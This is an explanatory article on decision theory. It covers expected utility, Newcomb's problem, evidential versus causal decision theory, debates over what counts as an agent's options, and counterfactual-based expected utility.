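# How Decision Theory Models the Alternatives an Agent Considers: Options, Counterfactuals and Uncertainty About One's Own Choice

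## Acts, outcomes and possible worlds: how a decision is modelled

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on what she should choose. Economists, statisticians and philosophers all work on it. Its normative branch, discussed here, concerns which choices are rational for someone with certain beliefs and goals, rather than how people actually choose. An agent who deliberates compares alternatives, such as what would happen if she took a job and what would happen if she turned it down. She will do only one of these things, so at least one side of the comparison is imaginary. A theory of rational choice therefore needs an account of how to construct the imagined alternative, including which facts to carry over from the actual world and which to let change.

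The details of this construction hardly matter for most everyday choices, but they matter a great deal in a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, about a box that may contain a million dollars. Decision theorists divided over it into two main schools, evidential and causal, which disagree about how an agent should imagine her options. The same question arises in the theory of conditionals, in game theory and in arguments about determinism.

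### Credence, utility and expected utility

The usual model breaks a decision into acts, states and outcomes. The acts are the agent's options. The states are circumstances outside her control that bear on how each act turns out. An outcome is what results from one act in one state, and its description must cover everything the agent cares about. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has the example of someone who finds a mushroom that may be a tasty paddy straw or a poisonous death cap:

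| | It is a paddy straw (0.8) | It is a death cap (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Eat it | a good meal (+1) | death (−100) |
| Leave it | an empty stomach (−1) | an empty stomach (−1) |

The numbers at the head of the columns are credences, the agent's degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers beside the outcomes are utilities, which measure how strongly she wants or dislikes each one. To evaluate an act, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by her credence in the corresponding state and adds up the products. In symbols, for an act A with outcomes O₁ to Oₙ in states S₁ to Sₙ:

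EU(A) = Cr(S₁)·U(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ)·U(Oₙ)

Eating comes to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, and not eating comes to −1. She should leave the mushroom alone, although eating it would most likely turn out well. "Expected" here means a weighted average, with probabilities as the weights. The word is slightly misleading, because nobody who eats the mushroom ends up with −19.2 units of anything, just as nobody rolls a 3.5, the expected value of a die roll.

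Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring utilities with lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is offered a lottery whose only prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we look for the chance of Cardiff at which she would be indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, which is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, and only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful.

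Philosophers usually define the rows and columns of the table in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and a proposition is the set of worlds where it is true. "It rains at noon" is the set of all worlds in which it rains at noon, and it is true if the actual world is one of them. In the simplest case, with finitely many worlds, an agent's credences in the individual worlds add up to 1, and her credence in a proposition is the sum of her credences in the worlds it contains. A partition divides the set of all worlds into propositions that do not overlap, so exactly one of them is true. The columns of a decision table form a partition, which is why the credences at their heads add up to 1. The options, which are the rows, form another. Each cell is the set of worlds that belong to both its row and its column, and it usually contains many worlds, which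 differ in ways the agent does not care about.

### The student who does not study

A student wonders whether to study for an exam. Either I will pass, he thinks, in which case studying is wasted effort, or I will fail, in which case it is wasted too. So he stays in bed. The example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is an old kind of fallacy, and it is worth seeing exactly where it goes wrong. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supplies utilities for it:

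| | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

One option dominates another when it leads to a better outcome in every state. Here, not studying is better by 4 units in the left column and by 6 in the right, so it has the higher expected utility whatever credences we assign to the two states, as long as we use the same credences for both options.

The mistake is to use the same pair of weights for both rows when the student's chance of passing depends on whether he studies. Suppose his credence that he will pass is 0.9 if he studies and 0.2 if he does not. Studying then comes to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so he should get up and study. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory* gives another example of the fallacy, in which a man who has to drive home from a party could argue himself into drinking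 because a crash is no worse drunk than sober and an uneventful drive is more fun after a few drinks.

Instead of changing the weights from row to row, the student could redraw the columns so that they no longer depend on what he does. He might use facts about how his result depends on his effort, such as that he would pass either way, or that he would pass only if he studied. "Depend" is ambiguous, however. Passing is logically independent of studying, since all four combinations are possible, but logical independence is too weak to save the argument. He needs either probabilistic independence, meaning that his credence in each state is the same on the assumption of either act, or causal independence, meaning that neither act influences which state obtains. In the exam, passing is neither probabilistically nor causally independent of studying, so it makes no difference which he asks for.

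One event can be evidence for another without influencing it. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. That is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, though the first toss has no influence on the second. The standard measure of this evidential connection is conditional credence, Cr(S | A) = Cr(S and A) / Cr(A), the share of A's probability that lies in worlds where S is also true. If an agent's own act can likewise be evidence for a state without influencing it, she has to decide whether her weights should follow the evidence or the influence.

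### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions

Two frameworks dominate the subject, and they represent options differently. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage treated an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every state. For example, going for a stroll without an umbrella is the function that assigns a miserable wet stroll to "rain" and a very comfortable one to "no rain". The expected utility of an act f is the sum of P(s)·u(f(s)) over all states s, where P is the same probability function for every act. The student therefore can't use his table until he finds states that are independent of his acts.

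Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, then there is exactly one probability function, and a utility function unique up to its zero and unit, on which she ranks acts by expected utility. In principle, we can therefore infer her beliefs from her preferences. But the proof requires her to have preferences among all the functions from states to outcomes, many of which no one could perform. One of them yields the miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Describing outcomes more carefully makes this problem worse, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out. If lemonade is better on hot days, the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather", and some function then assigns that outcome to a state in which it is cold. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions an act that makes a nuclear attack depend on a coin flip.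 It also objects that Savage's agent has no credences about her own acts, since she assigns no probability to "I choose this act".

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed the division in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). For him acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and an act is just a proposition that the agent can make true (what that requires is a question of its own). He defined the desirability of any proposition p by cutting it into smaller propositions p₁ to pₙ, the different ways in which p might be true, and averaging:

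Des(p) = Des(p₁)·P(p₁ | p) + … + Des(pₙ)·P(pₙ | p)

The formula works for both "I study" and "it rains on Saturday". Every partition gives the same answer, so the student can keep his pass and fail columns. Each part of a partition can itself be an uncertain prospect instead of a final outcome. Only propositions with a probability above zero enter the ordering, so nobody has to rank impossible acts.

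In Jeffrey's theory, an agent can also have credences about what she will choose, so the theory can represent an act as evidence. Some philosophers, including Isaac Levi, deny that such credences make sense. Unlike Savage's theory, Jeffrey's also does not derive a unique probability function from an agent's preferences. The same preferences can fit two functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more probable. Economists who want to infer beliefs from behaviour have mostly continued to use Savage's theory.

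Neither formalism represents causal influence. Jeffrey's conditional probabilities reflect any correlation between an act and a state, whatever the reason for it. In Savage's framework, the modeller must decide which states are independent of the acts before applying the formalism, which does not specify what kind of independence to require.

### Supposing as news and supposing as change

Ordinary language has two constructions for imagining that something is so, and they match the two sorts of dependence. Compare:

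- If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, someone else would have.

*If Oswald had not killed Kennedy* (Rott 2016) traces the pair to the philosopher Ernest Adams, though the wording varies. Almost everyone accepts the indicative sentence, the one with "did", because Kennedy was certainly shot. Someone who thinks that Oswald acted alone will reject the subjunctive sentence, the one with "would have". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, Adams held that conditionals are justified or unjustified, rather than true or false.

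Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and artificial intelligence, describes the two procedures in *Causal decision theories*. To illustrate them with invented numbers, suppose a historian has credence 0.97 that Oswald fired and nobody else was ready to, 0.02 that Oswald fired while a second gunman stood by in case he did not, and 0.01 that someone else fired and Oswald did not. She gives no credence to worlds where nobody shot Kennedy.

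If she supposes as news that Oswald did not do it, she rules out every world in which he did. That leaves the worlds that held 0.01 of her credence, which she scales up to 1. Someone else is the killer in all of them. If she supposes a change instead, she keeps every world. She takes each one as it was up to the moment of the shot, alters what Oswald does, and lets events run on from there. In the worlds that hold 0.97 of her credence, Kennedy drives on unharmed. In those that hold 0.02, the second gunman fires. In the remaining 0.01 there is nothing to alter, because someone else shot Kennedy. So her credence that someone else would have shot Kennedy is 0.03, compared with 1 under the first supposition, and she has not changed her mind about anything that actually happened.

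Philosophers call subjunctive conditionals "counterfactuals", but the name is misleading because the "if" part may be true. A doctor might argue that Jones took arsenic by saying that if he had taken it, he would have just the symptoms he now has. When an agent deliberates about what would happen if she took each option, the "if" part of one of these conditionals will also be true, because she will take one of the options.

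Supposing a change also requires more judgement than supposing that we learn some news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives Nelson Goodman's example of a dry match that nobody strikes. When we say that the match would have lit if someone had struck it, we assume that the room would still have had oxygen and the match would still have been dry. We don't assume that the match would have stayed unlit, although its staying unlit is also a fact and is logically compatible with striking it. We can't explain this choice by saying that we keep whatever would still have been true, because that is another counterfactual. For the Oswald example, "keep the past and change the act" seems a good enough rule.

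### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that forces a choice between the two kinds of supposition, and Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, brought it to philosophers. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Some time earlier, a predictor with an excellent record forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and nothing if the forecast was that she would take both. She knows all this, and she wants as much money as possible.

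| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and let utility be proportional to money. Weighting each outcome by its credence conditional on the act, as in Jeffrey's formula, gives:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
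- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

On these payoffs, taking one box has the higher value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

The argument for taking both boxes is dominance. The money is already in the opaque box or it is not, and nothing the agent does now can change that. Either way, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking only the opaque one. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to get as much as she can. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent knows what the advice would be without hearing it.

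The student in bed also had a dominance argument, and one-boxers and two-boxers each think the other side is repeating his mistake. A one-boxer objects that the probabilities of "expected one" and "expected two", like those of "pass" and "fail", change greatly from one row to the other. The one-boxer prefers the columns "prediction right" and "prediction wrong", which have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 in both rows and again give expected payoffs of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. A two-boxer replies that these are the columns that depend on the act, because the forecast has already been made and the agent's choice determines whether it is right.

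The main reason people give for taking one box is that one-boxers get rich. About ninety-nine of every hundred one-boxers leave with a million dollars, while about ninety-nine of every hundred two-boxers leave with a thousand. Two-boxers answer that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but buying the ticket didn't make them rich. The box was already full when the winning one-boxers chose, and each of them gave up an extra $1,000. That reply is decisive only for someone who already thinks that a choice's influence on the outcome is what counts, which may be why so few people change sides. Nozick found that nearly everyone thought the answer was obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it was. The Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

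Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should rank each option by its expected value given the news that she chooses it. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that she should rank each option by what would be likely to happen if she chose it, with everything outside her influence held fixed.

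## What counts as an option

Jeffrey's formula gives a value to any proposition with a probability above zero, including many that nobody could choose. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, mentions the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. Its expected utility is very high, but there is no sense in which anybody now ought to bring it about. Both evidential and causal decision theory therefore need a list of the propositions to compare. In Newcomb's problem the list is given, and the options are to take one box or both. In ordinary life someone has to draw up the list, and "the things the agent can do" is only a rough guide to what belongs on it.

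### Lewis's definition and the "can" of choice

In "Causal Decision Theory" (1981), the philosopher David Lewis defined an agent's options more exactly, as the most specific propositions about her present action that she can make true at will. Together, these propositions form a partition.

Lewis did not explain "at will", and "can" has several senses. In one sense, a pianist can play the piano even when there is no piano in the room. In another, someone with a prior engagement can't accept an invitation. And if determinism is true, so that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, then in a third sense nobody can do anything except what she actually does. Schwarz (2020) argues in *Objects of Choice* that none of these senses matters to decision theory. He compares falling out of a helicopter with reaching a junction on a hike. The person who falls will hit the ground whatever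 she believes and wants, but whether the hiker turns left or right depends on her beliefs and desires and on how she puts them together.

Schwarz places a decision between an agent's attitudes and her act. She can do something, in the relevant sense, if some decision available to her would bring it about. A decision is available to her if some possible variation in her beliefs and desires would lead her to make it. Without the decision, the account would count everything that a change in her psychology would bring about, which is too much. Some such change would make her believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but she can't adopt that belief by deciding to.

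This definition is compatible with determinism. The hiker's beliefs and desires may completely determine that she turns left, and it may still be true that she would have turned right if she had wanted to see the lake. The person falling from the helicopter lacks that kind of control whether or not determinism is true. People who build artificial agents use the same sense of "can" when they treat a program as choosing between actions, even though they assume that its design and inputs make its action predictable. An agent in a deterministic world therefore still has options, although determinism does cause trouble for CDT when we try to describe the world in which she chooses differently.

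### Raising a hand and crossing the Rubicon

Schwarz, in *What are our options?*, raises a simple objection to Lewis's definition. Suppose an agent can raise her hand at will but can do nothing about the fact that Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon. By raising her hand, she makes it true that she raises her hand and Caesar crossed the Rubicon, and by keeping it down she makes that conjunction false. So she can make the conjunction true at will, and it is more specific than "she raises her hand", which therefore isn't an option. The same goes for everything else she might do and for every other fact outside her control. All her options would entail that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, so they would not cover the worlds where he didn't and would not form a partition. Since the definition requires a partition, it implies that she has no options.

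If we answer that she can't make a conjunction true unless she has some influence on both halves, we must also say that she can't make it true that she raises her hand. "She raises her hand" is logically equivalent to the conjunction "she has a hand, and either she has no hand or she raises it", and she has no influence on whether she has a hand.

Schwarz thinks the problem is that the definition ignores what the agent believes. If she is certain that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, building the crossing into her options does no harm. But if she is unsure, and is on a quiz show where raising her hand means betting that he crossed, then describing her option as raising her hand in a world where Caesar crossed guarantees that she wins the bet.

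His berry example shows the same mistake in an everyday case. A walker finds a shrub whose berries are blueberries, but for all she knows they may be poisonous tutsan berries. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her credence that they are blueberries is 0.7, and that eating a blueberry is worth 1, eating a tutsan berry −20 and eating nothing 0.

- "She eats a berry from the shrub": 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−20) = −5.3
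- "She eats a blueberry from the shrub": 1 × 1 = 1

Both propositions would be true if she ate, and she can make either of them true. But supposing that she eats a blueberry, her credence that she has eaten a tutsan berry is zero, so the possibility of poison adds nothing to the expected utility. This happens whether she supposes that she learns she eats a blueberry or that she makes it true. If "eats a blueberry" counted as an option, she would have to conclude that she should eat, even though her credence in poison is 0.3.

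Schwarz tried to repair Lewis's definition by adding that no option may entail a fact that the agent is unsure of and cannot control. This seems to rule out "she eats a blueberry", which entails that the shrub bears blueberries. He later withdrew the repair. In Schwarz's *What are our options? (again)*, a man called Bob correctly suspects that the button in front of him is a light switch. Bob's options should be to press it or not to press it. Schwarz worried that the restriction also allows a strange alternative, "Bob presses the button if and only if it is a light switch", and its negation.

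Read literally, however, the restriction is too strict. "Bob presses the button" entails "Bob presses the button or the button is a light switch". This disjunction is true whatever Bob does, because the button is a light switch, but Bob is not certain of it. So the restriction excludes pressing the button. By the same reasoning, it also excludes not pressing the button and Schwarz's strange alternative.

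Another condition Schwarz discusses, which he calls Deliberational Certainty, does better. It counts a proposition as an option only if the agent could rationally become certain of it merely by making a decision. The idea goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that someone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing without having to observe it. By deciding to press the button, Bob can become confident that he will press it, and of anything that follows from his pressing it. He can't become confident this way that the button is a light switch, or that he presses it if and only if it is one.

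It isn't enough to require that the agent be certain she *can* make the proposition true. Suppose she has two berries and knows that one is a blueberry and the other a tutsan berry, but not which is which. She can be sure that some decision would lead to her eating the blueberry, but no decision would make her sure that she was eating it.

### Too little detail, and three conditions

A description can also contain too little. Suppose an agent will receive a reward if she closes her eyes unintentionally and a punishment if she closes them intentionally. She cannot make herself close them unintentionally, so she sensibly decides to keep them open. Having decided this, she thinks that if her eyes do close, it will probably be by accident. Let the reward be worth 10, the punishment −10 and open eyes 0, and let her credence be 0.9 that any closing would be unintentional. "She closes her eyes"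 then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, so it looks like the best option. But if she acted on this result, she would close her eyes intentionally and get the punishment.

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz proposes three conditions on the relation between an agent's options and the things she can do. One of them, Ability, requires that she can make each option true. Without this condition, the options of a hiker at a junction could include "she lifts off into the sky". If that option had the highest value, as it might well, we would have to call her irrational for staying on the ground.

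Maximality requires that no option entail another. If raising the left hand and raising the right hand are options, raising a hand is not a further option. In the eye-closing case, once "she closes her eyes intentionally" is on the list, the vaguer "she closes her eyes" must be removed. Howard Sobel argued that including a vague option that merely groups more specific ones is harmless in EDT, because it never comes out best unless they do, but that in CDT it can.

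Cover requires that, for anything the agent can make true, there is an option such that it would be true if she chose that option. At the junction, this rules out a list that contains turning left but not turning right. Cover causes the most trouble of the conditions, though it looks the most trivial. Jeffrey described an experienced marksman who adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle as he aims at a distant target. His control is so fine that he is in effect choosing between thousands of slightly different configurations of his joints. Cover requires a separate option for each configuration, and Deliberational Certainty requires that he be able to become certain of each one just by deciding, though he could not even describe them. Schwarz doesn't think the marksman only chooses to aim while his nervous system does the rest, because the marksman's goals and information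 explain why he points the rifle in one direction rather than another, as we expect of a voluntary choice.

Even a coarse description such as "she raises her arm" fails Deliberational Certainty if we insist on complete certainty, because a muscle might have stopped working since she last used it. Many philosophers have therefore taken options to be mental rather than bodily.

### Hedden: options are decisions

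Hedden starts from three purposes that a rational "ought" is supposed to serve: guiding an agent's choice, letting others judge that choice, and predicting what she will do if she is rational. He concludes that an account of options must meet three constraints. Under the ability constraint, something is an option for an agent only if she is able to do it. Under the belief constraint, she must also believe that she is able to do it. Under the supervenience constraint, agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options.

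Hedden's main example is a hiker called Jane, who comes to a creek. She is able to ford it, and this would be better than looking for a crossing upstream or turning back. But the water is fast and up to mid-thigh, and she seriously doubts that she can get across. Hedden denies that she ought to ford the creek. The calculation that favours fording has the same fault as the one that favours eating a blueberry. Fording the creek includes getting across, so on the supposition that she fords it, her credence that she tries and gets swept away is zero. The calculation therefore gives no weight to the outcome she is most worried about.

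To support the supervenience constraint, he adds a Twin Jane who has the same beliefs and desires but faces a creek she cannot ford. If fording were an option for Jane alone, Jane might be irrational for walking home while Twin Jane was not, although neither could tell which of the two she was. We would also have to predict that two hikers in the same state of mind will set off in different directions.

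These constraints rule out the obvious candidates. If options are whatever the agent is able to do, fording the creek is an option for Jane despite her doubts. If they are whatever she believes she can do, an overconfident hiker has an option that she is unable to take. If they are whatever she knows she can do, two equally confident hikers can have different options because only one of them is right. Hedden proposes that an agent's options are the decisions she is able to make at that moment. Jane can decide to try to ford the creek, and the value of that decision depends partly on the chance that she will fail.

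For this to satisfy the supervenience constraint, the decisions an agent can make must depend only on her state of mind. Hedden finds that claim plausible on any attractive theory of decisions. Michael Bratman, for instance, held that an agent can decide to do anything unless she believes she wouldn't carry out the decision.

The proposal also handles cases where making a decision has bad consequences of its own. Suppose you would like to stay home from church, but you believe that God punishes people who decide to stay away and spares those who oversleep. If "staying home" is an option, it may look attractive because you might oversleep, but "deciding to stay home" lacks that appeal. In another of Hedden's examples, a professor would do best to accept an invitation and write the article, but he believes that if he accepts he will never write it. He ought to accept if "accept and write" is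 one of his options, but to decline if his options are simply to accept or to decline. For Hedden, the only options are the decisions the professor can make now, and given what the professor believes about himself, the best of these is to decline.

But perhaps an agent can fail to make a decision, as she can fail to cross a creek. Trying seems immune to this kind of failure. In *Trying without fail*, Holguín and Lederman (2024) argue that anyone who tries to try to do something is already trying to do it. For example, someone asked to lift a rock with only her mind may stare at it, scrunch up her face and imagine it rising. The rock doesn't move, but she has certainly tried. If options should be things that nobody can try and fail to do, this is a good argument for taking them to be tryings. However, it doesn't guarantee that every trying is available to an agent, because something might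 stop her before she tries.

### Koon: the dying duplicate

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a demon of roughly this kind, who watches your brain and steps in if you are about to make a certain decision. You can't make that decision, but nothing in your state of mind reveals this. Hedden replied that the rational "ought" does not apply to an agent whom such a demon is obstructing.

*Options Must Be External* (Koon 2020) gives an example in which rational criticism does apply. A man with some savings is deciding whether to invest them wisely, buy a dozen lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. Unknown to him, a guardian angel would redirect his thoughts if he were about to choose the woodchipper. He buys the tickets, so the angel never has to act. Surely we can still criticise him for not investing. Hedden later restricted his exemption to cases where a demon blocks the option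 that seems best to the agent. In response, Koon replaces the angel with an imp who prevents the man from deciding to invest. It would still be irrational for the man to choose the woodchipper over the lottery tickets.

Koon's main argument needs no demon, and it is meant to show that the ability and supervenience constraints together leave nobody with any options:

1. For any agent at any time, there could be a mental duplicate of her who dies in the next instant, perhaps under a bus she never saw.
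2. Doing anything takes time, even making a decision, so the duplicate can't exercise any option.
3. By the ability constraint, the duplicate therefore has no options.
4. By the supervenience constraint, the agent has no option that her duplicate lacks.
5. So the agent has no options either.

The duplicate only has to be possible, because the supervenience constraint covers every possible agent in the same state of mind. Widening the constraint to cover all the agent's internal mental states doesn't help, since the duplicate shares those too. Hedden accepts elsewhere that an ideally rational agent would meet the demands of rationality instantly. But making that assumption here would give options only to beings who can act instantly, and the theory was supposed to be about people.

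Koon concludes that the supervenience constraint is false, and also gives up the idea behind it, that agents are never mistaken about which options they have. Koon keeps the ability constraint, because without it an agent might be at fault for not having cured cancer last Tuesday. Koon admits that this view lets the man in the imp case escape a criticism that he seems to deserve. If he buys tickets while wrongly believing that he could have invested, he has still taken the best option he had.

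Without supervenience, there is less reason to require that options be mental. Koon suggests that an option is a complete combination of the smallest movements under the agent's conscious control, one for each muscle or mental faculty. Setting out for Damascus left foot first is then a different option from starting with the right. This makes the list of options enormous, but judging by the marksman example, any accurate list will be. The more serious difficulty is that bodily movements can fail. Schwarz points out that "she raises her arms" entails that the agent is not paralysed. If she dreads paralysis and gives it some small credence, raising her arms looks better than keeping them down merely because supposing that she raises them rules out paralysis. Koon would need a further condition on the agent's beliefs to block this, and a condition that required less than certainty would still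 leave out the risk of failure.

One could instead keep supervenience and drop ability. *Options as mentalia*, a 2026 conference abstract, identifies options with an agent's mental representations of courses of behaviour that she takes to be feasible for her. Someone deciding where to have dinner chooses only among the restaurants she has thought of. Similarly, an overconfident hiker who thinks she can ford a creek has fording it as an option, even if she can't do it. This may be right as a description of how people deliberate, which is what the abstract offers, but it is less suitable for a theory of what they ought to do.

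### Schwarz's virtual options

Schwarz thinks Hedden was nearly right, but that decisions need describing too, and ordinary descriptions of them lead back to the same problems. "He decides to shoot at the target" fits thousands of the marksman's alternatives. "He decides to put his joints in exactly this configuration" fits only one, but that decision isn't among his options. If it were, he would be irrational not to win a prize offered for making it, and he clearly wouldn't be. A person can also be unsure exactly what she has decided, or whether she has the willpower to decide it.

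Jeffrey also proposed representing an option by a set of probabilities instead of a single proposition. A robot on a slippery floor might have the option of moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2. But these probabilities change when the robot learns that the floor is wetter than it thought, and Jeffrey's model does not explain how the robot could work out the new ones.

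Schwarz's solution comes from the way engineers build such robots. The robot's decision system can send various signals to its motors. For each signal, the robot's probability function includes a primitive element, a tag such as X, which the robot selects to send that signal. X is logically independent of every ordinary proposition, including "I move left" and "I send a current down the red wire", but the robot can learn from experience that selecting X is usually followed by a movement to the left, and that this is less likely on a wet floor. Schwarz proposes modelling all rational agents this way. An agent's options are "virtual" propositions, one for each internal state that can control her behaviour.

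In the berry case, suppose there is a 3% chance that the walker's arm won't move as she intends. Conditional on the tag X, her credences might be 0.68 that she eats a blueberry, 0.29 that she eats a tutsan berry and 0.03 that nothing happens. X is then worth 0.68 × 1 + 0.29 × (−20) + 0.03 × 0 = −5.12. This calculation includes all the risks, because X entails nothing about berries or arms. She can become certain of X when she chooses it, because doing so rules out no way the world might be. The tags also satisfy Cover, because the marksman can have thousands of them without being able to describe the configurations they produce. Maximality holds because Schwarz stipulates that no tag entails another.

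Decision tables can stay much as they are. Writing "eat a berry" in a row is usually harmless if the chance of failure is small or would make little difference to the comparison. For Jane, the chance of failure would make a great difference, so her table should have "try to ford the creek".

Economists, however, can't replace their objects of choice with tags. They often derive an agent's utilities from her stable dispositions to choose, and nobody has a stable disposition to select whichever tag makes her say "yes", because her choice depends on whether she is offered a piece of cake or a saucer of mud.

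Schwarz's account meets the ability requirement only because he excludes the problem cases by stipulation. If a demon would strike you down before you could decide to turn left, the tag for turning left is still in your probability space, although you can't select it. Schwarz responds by limiting decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions. He concedes that he may also have to exclude agents who merely suspect that there is a demon. Such a suspicion seems an excellent reason not to decide to turn left. But on the supposition that you do decide to turn left, no demon has stopped you, so the danger has probability zero, which is the berry problem again, now for decisions instead of acts.

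Schwarz's proposal also has the philosophical drawback that its options are not ways that nature might be, whereas Jeffrey wanted acts to be ordinary propositions because agents are part of nature. In his later paper *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz says that to an agent designed this way, her options would seem to be always available and to enter the world from outside, with effects but no causes. He thinks this picture is false of us and perhaps of any possible agent. He suspects that the only accurate alternative would be to describe agents as physical systems, which would be far harder to work with, and that we may do best to go along with the fiction.

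## What would happen if I did it: expected utility from counterfactual conditionals

Once an agent has listed her options, she has to work out what each would lead to. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested that she calculate an option's expected utility by weighting the utility of each outcome by the probability that it would follow if she chose that option. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed this suggestion into the earliest version of causal decision theory, published in 1978. It relies on Stalnaker's 1968 account of when a sentence such as "if I took only one box, I would get a million dollars" is true.

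### Nearest worlds

On Stalnaker's account, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if C is true in the nearest possible world where A is true, which is the one that differs least from the actual world. Nobody strikes Goodman's dry match, but in the nearest world where someone does, the room still has oxygen and the match is still dry, so it lights. If A is actually true, the nearest world where it is true is the actual one, so the conditional is true if and only if C is true. If A is true in no possible world, Stalnaker counts the conditional as true.

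Adding detail to the "if" part of a counterfactual can change which world we consider and reverse the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* gives the example of someone who has just lost a race. If she were an Olympic athlete, she would have won. If she were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, she would have lost. If she were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg and had been racing snails, she would have won.

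This explains Howard Sobel's warning that a vague option can cause problems in CDT. Suppose a predictor who is never wrong has hidden a prize under whichever of two cups an agent is going to choose, and she thinks she is equally likely to choose either. She would win by choosing the left cup only if the prize is there, so her credence that she would win if she chose it is 1/2, and the same goes for the right cup. But the nearest world where she chooses *a* cup is the actual world, in which the prize is under the cup she chooses. Her credence that she would win if she chose a cup is therefore 1. If "choose a cup" were listed as a third option, it would have a higher expected utility than either specific option, although she can only carry it out by taking one of them.

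Stalnaker assumed that there is always exactly one nearest world where A is true, and Lewis disagreed. If nobody tosses a fair coin, a world where it is tossed and lands heads seems no nearer than one where it is tossed and lands tails. Sometimes there may be no nearest world. Among worlds where a one-inch line is longer than an inch, one where it is 1.01 inches long is nearer than one where it is 1.1 inches long, and one where it is 1.001 inches long is nearer still. Lewis therefore counted a conditional as true if some world where A and C are both true is nearer than every world where A is true and C is false. When there are nearest A-worlds, this means C must be true in all of them. So for Lewis it is false that the coin would have landed heads if tossed, and also false that it would have landed tails. Stalnaker held that it would have landed one way or the other, though there may be no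 fact about which.

### The formula

Write A > O for "if the agent chose A, outcome O would result". The expected utility of an option, on the theory of Stalnaker and of Gibbard and Harper, is then

EU(A) = Cr(A > O₁)·U(O₁) + … + Cr(A > Oₙ)·U(Oₙ)

To find Cr(A > O), the agent adds up her credences in all the worlds where the conditional is true, including worlds where she does not choose A. The historian's credence of 0.03 that someone else would have shot Kennedy was such a sum.

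Suppose the student in bed has credence 0.2 that he would pass whatever he did, 0.7 that he would pass only if he studied, and 0.1 that he would fail whatever he did. His credence that he would pass if he studied is then 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, and his credence that he would pass if he didn't is 0.2. These are the weights he used before, so studying again has the higher expected utility. CDT and EDT agree here because studying is evidence of passing only to the extent that it helps him pass. Gibbard and Harper called the evidential quantity "value" and the causal one "utility".

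The formula assumes that for every option there is a particular outcome that would result if the agent chose it. If the option is to toss a coin, there may be no such outcome, and other versions of the theory allow for this.

### Newcomb's problem again

Let p be the agent's credence that the million is in the opaque box. Since her choice doesn't affect what the box holds, her credence that she would find the million is p for both options.

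- One box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking one, whatever p is. If utility is not linear in money, the size of the advantage can vary with p. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, sets the utilities of $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 at 0, 10, 100 and 101. The expected utility of taking both boxes is then higher by 10 − 9p, which is never less than 1.

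The agent's value for p will depend on what she expects to do. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the figures are as follows:

| Her credence that she will take one box | p | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost 1 | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| almost 0 | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

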